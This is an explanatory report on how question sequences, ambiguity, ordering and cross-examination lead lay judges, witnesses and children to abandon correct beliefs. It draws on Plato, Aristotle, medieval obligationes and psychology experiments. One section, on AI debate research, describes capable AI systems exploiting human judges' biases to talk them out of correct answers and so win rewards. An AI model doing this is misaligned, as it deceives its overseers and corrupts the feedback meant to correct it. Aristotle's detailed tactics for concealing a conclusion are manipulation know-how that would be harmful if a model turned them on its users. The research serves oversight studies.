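# Can Skilled Questioning Lead Lay Judges to Abandon Correct Beliefs?

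## What does it mean to be questioned out of a correct belief?

To question someone out of a correct belief is to lead them to give up something true through a series of questions, each of which they answer sensibly. Adeimantus, one of Socrates' companions, describes a similar experience in Plato's *Republic*. Socrates has just argued in small steps that philosophers ought to rule. Glaucon has agreed at each step, accepting that a lover of wisdom must love truth, cannot be greedy or cowardly, and needs a good memory. Adeimantus objects that although nobody can contradict any of this, people who hear Socrates argue feel that he has misled them. They think that because they lack skill at question and answer, each step takes them slightly off course, until "these littles accumulate", in Benjamin Jowett's translation, and their first opinions are overturned. Adeimantus compares them to weak draughts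 players whom a stronger player has shut in until they have no piece left to move.

In Jowett's translation, the beaten players are right all along, but in the Greek Adeimantus claims only that losing the exchange does not change the truth, a claim that holds whether the loser was right or wrong. His own example shows how hard it can be to tell whether the loser was right. He says anyone can see that most people who stay in philosophy too long turn out odd or worse, and that even the best of them are useless to their cities. Socrates agrees, and offers a parable to explain why philosophers should rule all the same. The hearer had an observation that he could not fit into the argument, and Socrates accepted it without accepting that it refuted the conclusion.

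The relevant cases are only those in which the person was right at the start and someone can establish that without relying on who won the argument. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments on questions with a known answer.

In this report, a lay judge is anyone who must decide whether a claim is true and knows less about it than the person questioning them or arguing before them. Jurors are lay judges, and so is a patient weighing a surgeon's advice. A questioner is a person or system that asks questions to lead someone to a particular conclusion, so a doctor who asks where it hurts because she wants to know is not a questioner.

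In court, such questioning takes the form of cross-examination, in which the opposing side tries to test or undermine a witness's testimony. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One*, a study of repeated eyewitness interviews, reports that judges and lawyers tend to read changes in testimony as signs of poor memory or dishonesty, although accuracy and consistency are not strongly related. If counsel leads a witness to abandon one correct detail, the court may therefore doubt the witness's other correct details too.

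Public argument raises the same worry, but with fewer formal rules. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either one advocate, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, or two advocates on opposite sides. Judges who began with mainstream scientific views went from correct to incorrect in 22.9% of cases with one advocate and in 8.6% with two.

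The question also matters for AI oversight. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that developers rely on human feedback to shape AI systems, and that systems more capable than their judges may learn to exploit the judges' biases. One proposal is to have people decide between such systems' arguments on questions those people could not settle alone. If a system can persuade its judge to abandon correct answers, the judge ends up rewarding it for doing so.

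### Answering and listening

Adeimantus speaks of Socrates' hearers and then describes the troubles of people who answer, so he treats two importantly different positions as the same. A judge may answer the questions himself, as Glaucon does, or listen while someone else answers, as Adeimantus has been doing.

A judge who answers questions can be refuted with premises he has granted. *Cross-Examining Socrates* (Beversluis, 2000), a defence of the people whom Socrates refutes, describes how this happens. The answerer enters the conversation without knowing that its purpose is refutation. He is free to reject the propositions Socrates puts to him, but they look harmless, even obviously true, so he sees no reason to. Once he has assented, each answer binds him, and the contradiction at the end seems to be his own doing. Because he granted every premise, he has a reason to accept the result that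 no bystander has.

It is easier to escape an argument made in continuous speech than one made through questions. Beversluis points to Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, where the sceptic Philo argues for several pages against Cleanthes' claim that the order of nature shows a designer. Cleanthes escapes by rejecting an early premise that he had never agreed to. If Philo had first asked him about that premise and he had said yes, rejecting it later would have meant taking back his own answer.

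The listener has made no such admissions, but he depends on somebody else's answers. Berkeley's *Three Dialogues* relies on this dependence. By Beversluis's account, Berkeley hoped that readers who shared the materialism of his character Hylas would drop it as they watched Hylas lose. Whether they should depends partly on how well Hylas argued. Blundell (1992) observes in *Character and Method in Plato's Republic* that any skilful arguer may bring a less skilful one to agree, and that the agreement establishes neither the argument nor its conclusion. Glaucon allows for this as a listener when, after watching Socrates defeat the sophist Thrasymachus, he complains that Thrasymachus gave up too soon and asks to hear the case argued again. But Glaucon is good at argument, whereas a lay judge who knows little about the subject often cannot tell a weak position from a weak defence of a strong one.

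A witness may abandon a correct answer under questioning, and jurors who had believed her may then abandon it too. These are separate events with separate causes, so an experiment on people who are questioned does not by itself show how questioning affects people who listen to it.

### Four ways it can end

A witness might correctly remember a green car and then face twenty questions from counsel about the street lamps, her distance from the road and what she told the police. Afterwards she may adopt the false view that the car was blue. She may suspend judgement and say that she no longer knows. She may still think it was green but be less sure. Or she may say "blue" because she wants to leave the stand, while still believing it was green. This is called compliance, which means giving the answer the questioner wants without coming to believe it.

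Socrates wanted his questioning to end in suspended judgement. His method of refutation, the elenchus, uses a person's own answers to contradict what he first said, and Beversluis stresses that Socrates valued the perplexity that follows. In the *Meno*, a slave boy confidently gives wrong answers to a geometry problem and, after some questions, admits that he does not know. This is progress for him because he began in error, but for someone who began with the right answer the same admission is a loss, though a smaller one than adopting a false belief. The loss would matter less if doubt reliably led people to find out more. However, *Curiosity as Non Sequitur of Socratic Questioning* (1980) analyses the dialogues and finds that curiosity does not follow from the questioning, and that the most successful respondents were curious before it began.

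Many experiments cannot record suspended judgement because they make the judge choose between two answers, even if he would rather say "I don't know". A confidence rating can capture some of that uncertainty. Carro and colleagues asked their judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after. A judge whose confidence in the correct answer drops from 90 to 55 still counts as correct, but he now holds that answer weakly, and more pressure might well change his mind. Confidence does not always fall when accuracy does. In the sessions where a single advocate argued for one answer, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while the share of correct answers fell slightly.

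Compliance is the hardest to detect from outside. Thrasymachus maintains that injustice pays, and Socrates manoeuvres him, blushing and sweating, into conceding that the just man is the wise and good one. Blundell argues that from then on Thrasymachus cooperates only superficially, agreeing "according to your argument", and keeps his convictions. He isn't an example of someone losing a correct belief, since Socrates and most readers think he is wrong about injustice; he shows only how far what a person says can differ from what he believes. Polemarchus, earlier in the same book, happily accepts arguments that Blundell calls more or less dubious. Someone who saw only a list of their answers could easily think the two men were equally persuaded. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to ask again later, in private, when the questioner is gone and they have nothing to gain from pleasing him.

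### Counting the losses

The simplest way to measure the effect of questioning is to compare the share of judges who are right before and after, but this is a poor way to measure whether judges were questioned out of correct beliefs. Suppose 100 judges answer a question with two possible answers, 70 get it right, and someone then questions all of them.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
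|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Wrong at first | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

Accuracy has risen from 70% to 71%, even though 14 of the 70 people who had the right answer have lost it. Reporting only the accuracy figures would make the questioning look harmless, or even slightly useful. The loss rate is the proportion of initially correct judges who end with an incorrect answer, here 14 out of 70, or 20%. The correction rate is the proportion of initially incorrect judges who end with the correct answer, here 15 out of 30, or 50%.

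The two rates and the starting point together fix the final accuracy. If *a* is the share of judges who start out right, *L* the loss rate and *C* the correction rate, then

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *L*) + (1 − *a*)*C*.

Accuracy stays level when *a* equals *C*/(*L* + *C*), which is about 71% with these rates. Questioning lowers accuracy in groups that start above that level and raises it in groups that start below. For example, a group of 100 people with 50 correct at first would end with 65 correct, while one with 90 correct at first would end with 77. The same questioning can therefore seem helpful in one sample and harmful in another only because their initial accuracy differed.

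The consultancy arm of the study by Carro and colleagues produced results close to the worked example. (In a consultancy, one expert, here an AI model, argues for an assigned answer, true or false, and the judge may question the expert.) Of 80 human judges, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards, but 18 had gone from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. The loss rate was therefore 44% (18 of the 41 who started out right) and the correction rate 41% (16 of the 39 who started out wrong). The paper reports 22.5% and 20% because it divides by all 80 judges. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a reader who compares studies has to check which one each study uses. Because the judges asked the questions and the expert answered, these figures are more useful for showing how to count changes of mind than for showing how much influence a questioner has.

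### Why some judges must simply be asked again

A more awkward problem is that guessing alone could produce almost exactly the result in the table, which seemed to show a fifth of the correct judges being argued out of the truth. Suppose that 40 of the 100 judges know the answer and the other 60 toss a coin. On average, 30 of the coin-tossers will be right by luck, which gives 70 correct judges. If everyone then answers the same question again without having been questioned, the 40 who know will repeat their answers. The other 60 will toss their coins again, and on average 15 of the 30 who were right will become wrong, while 15 of the 30 who were wrong will become right. The loss rate is 21%, the correction rate is 50%, and accuracy is still 70%.

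So a study needs a control group of judges, chosen at random from the same pool, who answer, wait and answer again without being questioned in between. Carro and colleagues had no such group. Their consultancy judges began at 51% correct on a choice between two answers, about what random guessing would produce. Random guessing would also have produced loss and correction rates near 50%. Guessing probably doesn't explain all the changed answers, because only a quarter of the judges in the same study who read a debate between two opposed advocates changed theirs, compared with more than two fifths after consultancy. But reading a debate also influences judges, so the debate group can't replace a control group that is simply asked again.

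People who are not guessing also change their answers, even when no opponent pushes them. In two experiments reported in *That's not what you said the first time*, participants tried to recall the same list of items several times, and their attempts differed in many places. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* describes witnesses who wrote down everything they remembered of an event every second or third day for two weeks. When they later recalled it freely, they reported more correct details and more incorrect ones.

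An experiment with AI models instead of human judges shows how badly the lack of a control can mislead. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models decide whether pieces of computer code were correct, first separately and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. On the pieces that could be followed through every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after a single exchange. Shu also told the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdict, and on a matched set of cases this alone reproduced 79.6% of the rise. The number of changed verdicts was nearly the same whether the models saw full arguments, bare verdicts, random verdicts or nothing. People may not behave like these models, but an experimenter who had run only the debate would have credited argument with a change that came mostly from reconsidering.

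A control group lets researchers subtract the errors that would have occurred without the questioning. If 10 of 70 initially correct judges switch to a wrong answer when an experimenter merely asks them again, and 14 of 70 switch after questioning, then the questioning accounts for about 4 of the 14, or a loss of about 6 percentage points instead of 20. The two groups should answer after the same delay and in the same setting. Judges in both groups may take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

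## How can a series of reasonable answers end in a falsehood?

Some changes of mind come from merely asking twice, but researchers still have to explain how the questions produce the rest. The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle with a known answer, shows that four questions can be enough to change someone's mind. A contestant on a game show faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and a goat behind each of the others. The contestant picks a door, say door 1. The host then opens door 3, shows a goat, and offers the contestant the chance to switch to door 2.

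Switching wins the car two times in three, but this result depends on the puzzle's assumptions. The car is equally likely to start behind any door, and the host knows where it is. He always opens a door that the contestant did not pick and that hides a goat, and he always offers the switch. If the contestant has picked the car, the host chooses at random which of the two goat doors to open.

Imagine a lay judge who correctly believes that switching doors in the Monty Hall problem wins two times in three. He once watched a friend play a few hundred rounds with playing cards, but he can't prove the result. A questioner asks him, "Are two doors still closed?" He says yes. "Is the car behind one of them?" The host has shown a goat behind the third door, so he says yes. "Can you see anything that favours either door?" The doors look the same, so he says no. "And when nothing favours either of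 two possibilities, are they equally likely?" He can't think why one would be more likely, so he says yes. "Then the car is as likely to be behind door 1 as behind door 2," says the questioner, "and you gain nothing by switching."

The mistake enters with the question about what favours either door. The doors look alike, but the host's choice to open door 3 favours door 2. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened door 2 or door 3, and he would have opened door 3 half the time. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. Each door began with one chance in three, so the two cases have probabilities of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The car is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 2, which gives that door a probability of 2/3.

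The judge will have trouble finding this mistake because he answered truthfully. He could see nothing favouring either door, and he said so. He then agreed that two possibilities are equally likely when nothing favours either, taking "nothing" to mean no evidence of any kind. The conclusion follows only if "nothing that I can see" and "no evidence of any kind" mean the same thing, and nobody asked him whether they do.

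The questions also leave out the host. Suppose he had forgotten where the car was, opened one of the other two doors at random, and happened to show a goat. The judge would give the same four answers, but the conclusion would be true, because a forgetful host would open door 3 half the time wherever the car was. The same answers therefore fit both a game in which switching gains nothing and one in which it doubles the chance of winning, and only the rules distinguish the two. A judge who rechecks his answers won't find a false one, because he needed a fifth question, about how the host chose which door to open. He might still insist that one of his answers must be wrong because switching does improve his chances, but he could not say which.

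### Doubts that add up

In the Monty Hall dialogue, the error comes from a single gap. A longer series can go wrong even though each answer is probably right. Suppose a judge gives 14 answers, each with a 95% probability of being true. If the answers are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95^14, or about 0.49, so it is slightly more likely than not that at least one is false.

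The probability that all 14 answers are true can be lower than it would be if the errors were independent. If no two answers can be false together, the chances of error add up to 14 × 0.05 = 0.70, and the probability that all the answers are true is 0.30. That probability is highest, at 0.95, when the answers are either all true or all false. A judge who does not know how his possible errors are related can conclude only that it is between 0.30 and 0.95.

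Suppose the 14 answers together logically rule out something the judge believed at the start. If that belief is true, at least one answer must be false, so the belief can't be more probable than there being a false answer. The probability of a false answer is about 0.51 if the answers are independent, and it can be as high as 0.70 if they are not. The judge can therefore think each answer 95% likely, accept that together they contradict his belief, and still consistently think the belief 70% likely. With 20 such answers, he could even be certain of it. But with only 14, he can't stay 90% sure of the belief and still think each answer 95% likely. He must become less sure of either the belief or some of the answers, and he can't determine which from the argument alone.

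A questioner who accepts only "yes" or "no" hides how sure the witness is of each answer. Counsel might ask the witness who saw a green car whether the street lamps gave yellow light, whether such light makes colours hard to tell apart, whether she was on the far pavement, whether it had begun to rain, and so on for 14 questions. She is fairly sure of each answer and says yes. On the record, a fairly sure yes looks the same as a certain one, and she may treat it as certain when the next question builds on it. If one of the 14 answers is false, counsel has not proved that she couldn't tell the colour, though she may still have been unable to.

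### Words that change their meaning

A judge who was certain of every answer would have no doubt of this kind, but a change in the meaning of a word could still mislead him. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, a treatise on arguments that only seem to refute, Aristotle compares words to the counters that people used for sums. He says that there are fewer words than things, so one word must stand for several things, and that people who are unskilled with words lose arguments just as people who are unskilled with counters lose to experts. In one of his examples, an answerer agrees that what belongs to the Athenians is their property, and that the same holds in other cases. The questioner then says that man belongs to the animal kingdom, and concludes that man is the property of the animal kingdom.

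Nobody believes that conclusion, so the listener goes back and finds the two senses of "belongs to". When a conclusion sounds less absurd, he has no such reason to check. Suppose a patient correctly believes a drug does too little to be worth taking. A questioner asks whether the trial found a significant effect. It did, in the statistician's sense that chance alone would seldom produce a difference so large. The questioner then asks whether it would be foolish to ignore a significant effect on one's health. It would, if "significant" means large enough to matter. Both of the patient's answers are true, yet he seems to have admitted that the drug is worth taking.

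Knowing the subject does not always help. Aristotle remarks that people without scientific training often refute scientists by confusing what is true of a thing as such with what is true of it incidentally. For example, a triangle is a figure, and its angles add up to two right angles, but not because it is a figure. A geometer knows this, but if he lacks practice in drawing distinctions, he may say yes to a question that blurs this one, or the audience may wrongly think he has.

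### Questions that contain an answer

The patient could have said no to either question. But some questions can't be answered directly without conceding the point at issue. If counsel asks the witness when the blue car braked, she concedes that the car was blue if she gives any time at all. To deny it, she has to reject the question, which can look evasive. Aristotle describes a related trick, joining several questions into one. If someone asks whether a group of things is good or bad, when some are good and others bad, either answer is false. He advises against giving a single answer to two questions, even when yes is true of both. People do so anyway, he says, because so many questions call for a distinction that they fear seeming obstructive if they draw it every time.

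A questioner can also offer a choice that leaves out the truth. To get someone to say that a man should obey his father in everything, Aristotle suggests asking whether one should obey one's parents in everything or disobey them in everything. Total obedience looks better next to total disobedience. Someone who sensibly believes that one should obey in some matters and not in others will not find that view among the options, and may give it up even though nobody has argued against it.

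### Chains of nearly identical cases

A careful judge can point to the flaw in an ambiguous or loaded question, but may find none in the sorites, a puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. Suppose he rightly believes that a healthy thirty-year-old can give informed consent to an operation and that a four-year-old cannot. A questioner asks whether someone who can consent today could also have consented yesterday. One day seems to make no difference, so he says yes. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, and about 9,500 such steps lead him from the thirtieth birthday back to the fourth, and so to the false conclusion that a four-year-old can consent.

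After three or four questions, the questioner can ask whether a single day could ever make the difference, and one "no" answers the rest of the 9,500. In *Topics*, his handbook on arguing by question and answer, Aristotle points out that a run of similar questions shows that the questioner is building up to a general claim. He advises the answerer to admit the particular cases if they are true, and to look for a counterexample to the generalisation. That advice is of little use here, because the judge would have to name the day on which a child becomes able to consent.

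Philosophers disagree about where such reasoning breaks down. Some hold that there is a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is. Others hold that in the middle cases it is neither true nor false that the person can consent. Still others hold that each step is very nearly true, and that the small shortfalls add up much as small doubts do. However that dispute is resolved, something is wrong with the reasoning, because the questioner can use the same steps to reach opposite conclusions, depending on where he starts. If one day never makes the difference, he can start from the four-year-old, who cannot consent, and conclude that no thirty-year-old can consent either.

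### The power to choose the order

Medieval logicians turned this power into a game. In the disputations called *obligationes*, an opponent put statements to a respondent, who had to grant, deny or doubt each one according to fixed rules. Walter Burley set out the standard rules at Oxford in 1302 (Read 2013, *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles*). No record of an actual game survives, and historians still argue about what the games were for. Read thinks they were exercises in logic. He cites a treatise from the 1330s that describes them as training the respondent to keep track of his answers, so that he would not grant incompatible statements.

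In the most common version, the opponent begins with a statement that the respondent agrees to treat as true throughout the game, even if he knows it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* gives the rules for answering later statements. The respondent must grant a new statement if it follows logically from the starting statement together with his earlier answers, and deny it if it conflicts with them. Any other statement counts as irrelevant, and he must grant it if he knows it is true, deny it if he knows it is false, and otherwise doubt it.

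In Burley's example, the respondent is neither in Rome nor a bishop, and the starting statement is "You are in Rome". The answer he must give next depends on which of two statements comes first.

| Order | Statement | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" statement first | You are not in Rome or you are a bishop | Grant | Irrelevant and true, because he is not in Rome |
| | You are a bishop | Grant | Follows from "You are in Rome" and the answer just given |
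| "Bishop" first | You are a bishop | Deny | Irrelevant and false |
| | You are not in Rome or you are a bishop | Deny | Conflicts with "You are in Rome" and the answer just given |

The respondent knows the same facts and follows the same rules in both games, yet he grants that he is a bishop in one and denies it in the other. The same trick can make him grant any statement that is compatible with the starting statement, as long as the starting statement is possible but known to be false. The opponent only has to ask him first whether it is true that either the starting statement is false or the other statement is true.

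A respondent who begins by admitting ignorance can still end by making a firm claim. In a case from Burley's *Obligations*, the starting statement is that the king is sitting or the respondent is running. The opponent first proposes that the king is sitting, and the respondent, who doesn't know, doubts it. The opponent then proposes that the respondent is running, which is false, so he denies it. When the opponent proposes again that the king is sitting, the respondent must grant it, although he has learned nothing about the king.

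Through all this the respondent never contradicts himself. Burley's rules guarantee that a player who follows them will never have to grant statements that cannot all be true together, but they still let the opponent lead him from one falsehood to another. The elenchus tests consistency, so a person can pass it and finish with more false statements than he began with.

Other logicians disliked the result and tried to change the rules. Richard Kilvington objected that someone who took seriously the supposition that he was in Rome would not grant the linking statement unless he really were a bishop. Read reports that, on one reading of his remarks, the respondent should judge irrelevant statements by whether they would be true if the starting statement were true, so earlier answers no longer matter. Roger Swyneshed tested each new statement against the starting statement alone. That also removes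 the effect of order, but it can require the respondent to grant statements that cannot all be true. Suppose you are sitting in Oxford and the starting statement is that you are in Rome or you are running. Under Swyneshed's rules you must grant that statement, then grant that you are not in Rome, and then grant that you are not running.

In ordinary questioning, unlike in the game, nobody has to begin by accepting a falsehood. But a judge who makes one early mistake, and whose questioner holds him to it, is in much the same position as the respondent who has agreed that he is in Rome. The questioner then needs a link from the mistake to the conclusion he wants, probably a more natural one than "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", which most people would find too odd to accept without wondering why he was asking.

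### Inclinations that conflict

A questioner can lead a judge to a falsehood without an early mistake if the judge is already inclined to accept statements that cannot all be true. List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, describes someone who considers connected statements one at a time. At each step he follows his inclination, unless his earlier decisions already imply an answer, in which case he accepts that answer. The process is path-dependent if the outcome depends on the order of the statements.

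List's 2002 working paper of the same title illustrates this with a man who finds each of five statements plausible on its own:

- Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- If they should be, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces crime by young people.
- If it does, it is justifiable.
- Compulsory national service is justifiable.

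If he hears the two statements about freedom first, he accepts them and must conclude that national service is not justifiable. He then accepts that it reduces crime, but has to deny that this would justify it. If he hears the two statements about crime first, he concludes that national service is justifiable and ends by denying that young people should be free to decide. He hears the same statements in both cases and makes only valid inferences.

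List proves that order can reverse a person's verdict on a statement in this way exactly when some of his inclinations, consistent among themselves, imply that the statement is true, and others, also consistent among themselves, imply that it is false. So a questioner cannot reverse the verdict by order alone if the person's inclinations are all consistent with one another. Order has a weaker effect on someone whose inclinations are consistent but incomplete. He may accept a statement after one sequence and leave it undecided after another, because he was not inclined to accept everything that followed from his other views. To be immune to both effects, he would have to see and accept every consequence of his beliefs among the statements under discussion. List leaves open how often people manage this, but it would be hard for a lay judge on an unfamiliar subject.

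The result also depends on the rule that earlier decisions bind later ones. List finds the rule natural where courts follow precedent or politicians would lose credibility by going back on their word. It also fits the people Socrates questions, whom Beversluis describes as bound by each answer they give. But List mentions another rule, under which a person keeps his inclination about the new statement and revises his earlier decisions, so a judge following it would not be stuck with his first answers. The model also treats acceptance as all or nothing, which List considers more suitable for questions of value than for questions of fact. A judge weighing evidence about a car or a drug could be 95% confident in some of his answers, and a conflict between them would then only mean that he needs to adjust his probabilities.

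*Framing as path dependence* applies the model to framing effects, in which people choose differently because of how the same problem is presented. On this account, a new presentation changes, among other things, the order in which people consider the relevant statements. The model is therefore relevant to judges who only listen, because whoever presents the case decides what they think about first.

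Groups of judges are more vulnerable than individuals, because the order in which they take up issues can mislead them even when every member is consistent. In an example that List adapts, three ministers vote on whether to spend more on education, health care and defence. Each minister favours a different two of the three increases, so every increase has a majority. All three ministers oppose higher taxes, but they agree that the country can afford all three increases only by raising taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise and must later turn down one of the increases. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and commit themselves to a tax rise that none of them wants. In the same way, a panel that settles a case one issue at a time could accept a statement that every member believes to be false.

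### Aristotle's advice to questioners

A questioner can exploit the order of questions more easily if the other person doesn't see where they lead. Aristotle devotes much of the first chapter of *Topics* VIII to hiding this. He is writing for a contest in which one person defends a thesis and the other tries to refute it by asking questions. He says the answerer should make any resulting absurdity look like the fault of the thesis and not his own. A lay judge questioned in the same way may give up something he believes, while the contestant risks only the thesis he is defending.

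Aristotle explains that an investigator working alone has no reason to hide anything and may well want premises as close as possible to the conclusion. A questioner has to hide his purpose because an answerer who sees what is coming may refuse premises that are true and familiar. Aristotle therefore advises him to ask for a more remote premise from which the one he needs follows. He should also collect the grounds for several intermediate conclusions without stating any of them, so that people still ask why the final conclusion is so when he states it. He should alternate between questions from different lines of argument, because related admissions side by side reveal the conclusion.

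Other parts of the advice concern the answerer's mood. The questioner should ask for an important premise as if it were only an illustration or served some other purpose, and he should not insist on it. He should occasionally object to his own argument, since people lower their guard with someone who seems impartial. He should mention that a view is generally held, because people hesitate to upset common opinion. He should usually ask for the point he most wants last, because people are most inclined to refuse the first things put to them. But he should ask for it first with people who think themselves clever at answering, because they agree readily at the start and quibble only at the end. He should also pad the argument with things it does not need, because a fallacy is harder to find among many details.

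In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle adds tactics a questioner can use against the answerer. The questioner can argue at length, because it is hard to keep many things in view at once, or quickly, because people who are falling behind look less far ahead. He can also make the answerer angry, because angry people take less care. After the answerer has granted several particular cases, the questioner can treat the generalisation as granted without asking about it, and the answerer may think he remembers agreeing. Aristotle considers the most unfair trick to be stating the conclusion as though it had been proved, instead of asking the answerer to grant it.

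With this advice, a questioner could improve on the four questions about the doors. He might begin with a coin hidden in one of two closed fists and ask whether the chances are even. The judge would correctly say yes. The questioner might ask the same about two sealed envelopes, talk for a while about the contestants and their lucky numbers, object on their behalf that luck might favour the first choice, and dismiss the objection. By the time he came to the doors, the judge would have accepted the principle several times in cases where it holds, and would have little reason to ask whether the host's knowing where the car is makes a difference. The questioner would then state that the two doors are equally likely, as though the judge had already agreed, instead of asking.

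Hiding the conclusion can also make each answer more honest. Aristotle observes that people are readier to say what they think when they cannot tell which answer the questioner needs. A judge who sees the conclusion coming may deny something true to protect a false belief, and hiding the conclusion prevents that. But it also prevents a judge with a true belief from checking, before he answers, whether his answers will support the conclusion the questioner plans to draw from them. Aristotle thought such traps were hard to foresee under questioning and easier to see at leisure, and he warned that even someone who understands an argument's weak point may think of it too late. The judge might find the gap in a few minutes if he had the host's rules and the four questions on paper, but under questioning he has only until the next question.

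## Do witnesses give up correct answers under cross-examination?

Children often give up correct answers under cross-examination. Adults do too, but there are fewer experiments on them, and the results conflict over which questions cause it. Psychologists can study this because they stage the event that the witnesses see, and so know the correct answers.

In 2003, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne published the best-known experiment on children. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, describes the method. Children aged five and six went on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked what they remembered and then asked them four yes-or-no questions. The interview stood in for direct examination, in which a witness answers questions from the side that called her. Eight months after the interview, the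 children watched a recording of it, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong.

The interviewer took the answers one at a time. If a child had said that she tried on handcuffs, the interviewer first got her to confirm it and then asked a series of questions about it. Some made little sense ("The handcuffs would have been pretty heavy, were they?"). Many were leading questions, whose wording suggests the answer wanted. Finally, the interviewer gave a reason for not believing her, such as that somebody had told her to say it, and asked whether that was what had really happened. Most of these reasons came from court transcripts.

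Eighty-five percent of the children changed at least one answer, and 33% changed all of them. They gave up correct answers as readily as incorrect ones. Afterwards, their accuracy did not differ reliably from the 50% expected from guessing, even among the many children who had made no mistakes in the first interview.

If correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to change, the loss rate equals the correction rate (counting answers here instead of judges). By the formula for final accuracy, the questioning then lowers accuracy whenever more than half of the answers start out right, and it lowers accuracy more when the witnesses' memories are better. If half of each kind of answer change, final accuracy is 50% however much the children remember, and someone who heard only the second interview would learn nothing about what happened at the police station.

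Older children resisted better. Zajac and Hayne (2006) repeated the experiment with nine- and ten-year-olds in *The negative effect of cross-examination style questioning on children's accuracy*. These children changed incorrect answers more often than correct ones, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers, and their overall accuracy fell. At that rate, a good memory is little protection. If 90% of a group's answers were right at first, only about 61% would be right at the end, even if the questioning corrected every wrong one.

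These two experiments compared the same children's answers before and after cross-examination, so some of the loss in accuracy might have come from being questioned twice. In 2012, O'Neill and Zajac tested this by cross-examining some children and asking others the original questions again. Both groups became less accurate, but Zajac and colleagues report that accuracy fell several times more after cross-examination, so repetition explains only a small part of the loss.

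### When the first answer is a lie

A questioner who challenges every answer will do some good if the answers are false. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, tested this with 149 children in two age groups, averaging six and nearly nine years old. Some children saw an adult's misdeed and received no coaching. Others saw it, but an adult coached them to deny it. A third group saw no misdeed, but an adult coached them to report one. All the children then had a direct examination, followed by either a second direct examination or a cross-examination.

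Most of the coached children told the lie in the first interview. Cross-examination got more of them to tell the truth than asking again did. This fits the view of the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who considered cross-examination the law's best instrument for getting at the truth. But cross-examination also led uncoached children who had told the truth to take it back, and it made children less accurate about neutral events.

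A smaller experiment also suggests that cross-examination can correct errors. In a study by Crossman, Segovia and Miller, an interviewer repeatedly suggested false details to 12 young children, and experienced trial lawyers later cross-examined them. Many of the children who had come to believe the false details then answered accurately, although with so few children the improvement was not statistically reliable.

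Whether cross-examination helps depends partly on how many of the witnesses' first answers are false, which a court does not know. In transcripts of real trials, 75% of children aged 5 to 13 who said they had been sexually abused changed at least one part of their testimony under cross-examination, and some withdrew the allegation. The transcripts do not show how many of those changes were corrections.

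### What the children still remembered

The children who said they had not tried on handcuffs may have come to believe it, or they may only have wanted the interviewer to stop. Zajac and colleagues also describe another experiment in the same series that helps to separate these possibilities. As before, five- and six-year-olds visited a police station and gave accurate accounts soon afterwards. An interviewer cross-examined some of them within three days and the rest after eight months, and accuracy fell to a similar level in both groups. One week later, a different adult, who had been on the trip but had not interviewed anyone, asked the original questions again. Accuracy returned to roughly its level before the cross-examination, and the children dropped nearly all the changes they had made.

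So the children still remembered what had happened. The simplest explanation is that they changed their answers to go along with the questioner, but some may have doubted themselves for a few minutes and recovered later. They may also have taken more care with someone who had been there and would know if they were wrong. Whatever the reason, their later correct answers wouldn't help at a trial if nobody asked them again.

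Children sometimes comply with much cruder pressure. In an experiment reported in *Lie for Me*, 54 children watched a chemist perform a magic show, and none claimed in their own accounts that he had broken a test tube. When an interviewer asked them outright to say that he had, 34 did so. A week later, after hearing that the first interviewer had made mistakes, about two thirds of those 34 took it back. However, five of the children claimed to have personally seen him break the tube. Most of the false statements look like compliance, but this is less certain for those five children.

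### Adults facing a barrister

In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some students then discussed it with a partner who, unknown to them, had seen a slightly different version. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined every student. The barrister knew that it would help an imaginary client if the student changed four particular points, and was free to use ordinary courtroom techniques.

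Under this questioning, 73% of the students changed at least one of the four points. Only 14% changed three, and nobody changed all four. The students changed correct answers as well as incorrect ones, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26% overall. But the barrister questioned every student, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy they would have lost through four weeks of forgetting. There were only 22 students, so each one accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of the 73%.

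A 1988 experiment by Turtle and Wells avoided the long delay. Adults and children watched a film of a simulated child abduction and, the next day, answered ten direct questions and ten cross-examination questions. Both groups did worse on the cross-examination questions. Turtle and Wells did not publish the details of their questions, so it is hard to judge how closely the questioning resembled a real cross-examination.

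### What the wording does by itself

Two larger experiments, carried out online, took away the barrister and varied the wording. The first had 181 adult participants and the second 352. They watched a series of photographs, with a spoken story, in which a woman steals things from a university department. After ten minutes of logic puzzles they answered 20 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Three to five days later they took a second test, which included these kinds of question about, for example, the colour of some blue lockers:

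| Kind of question | Wording, shortened | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Is it right that they were blue? | Yes |
| Negative | Is it not right that they were blue? | No |
| Double negative | Is it not right that they were not blue? | Yes |
| Leading | It is right that they were purple, isn't it? | No |
| Leading with feedback | Most people said purple. They're right, aren't they? | No |

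Participants saw the feedback only if they had answered no to the leading question.

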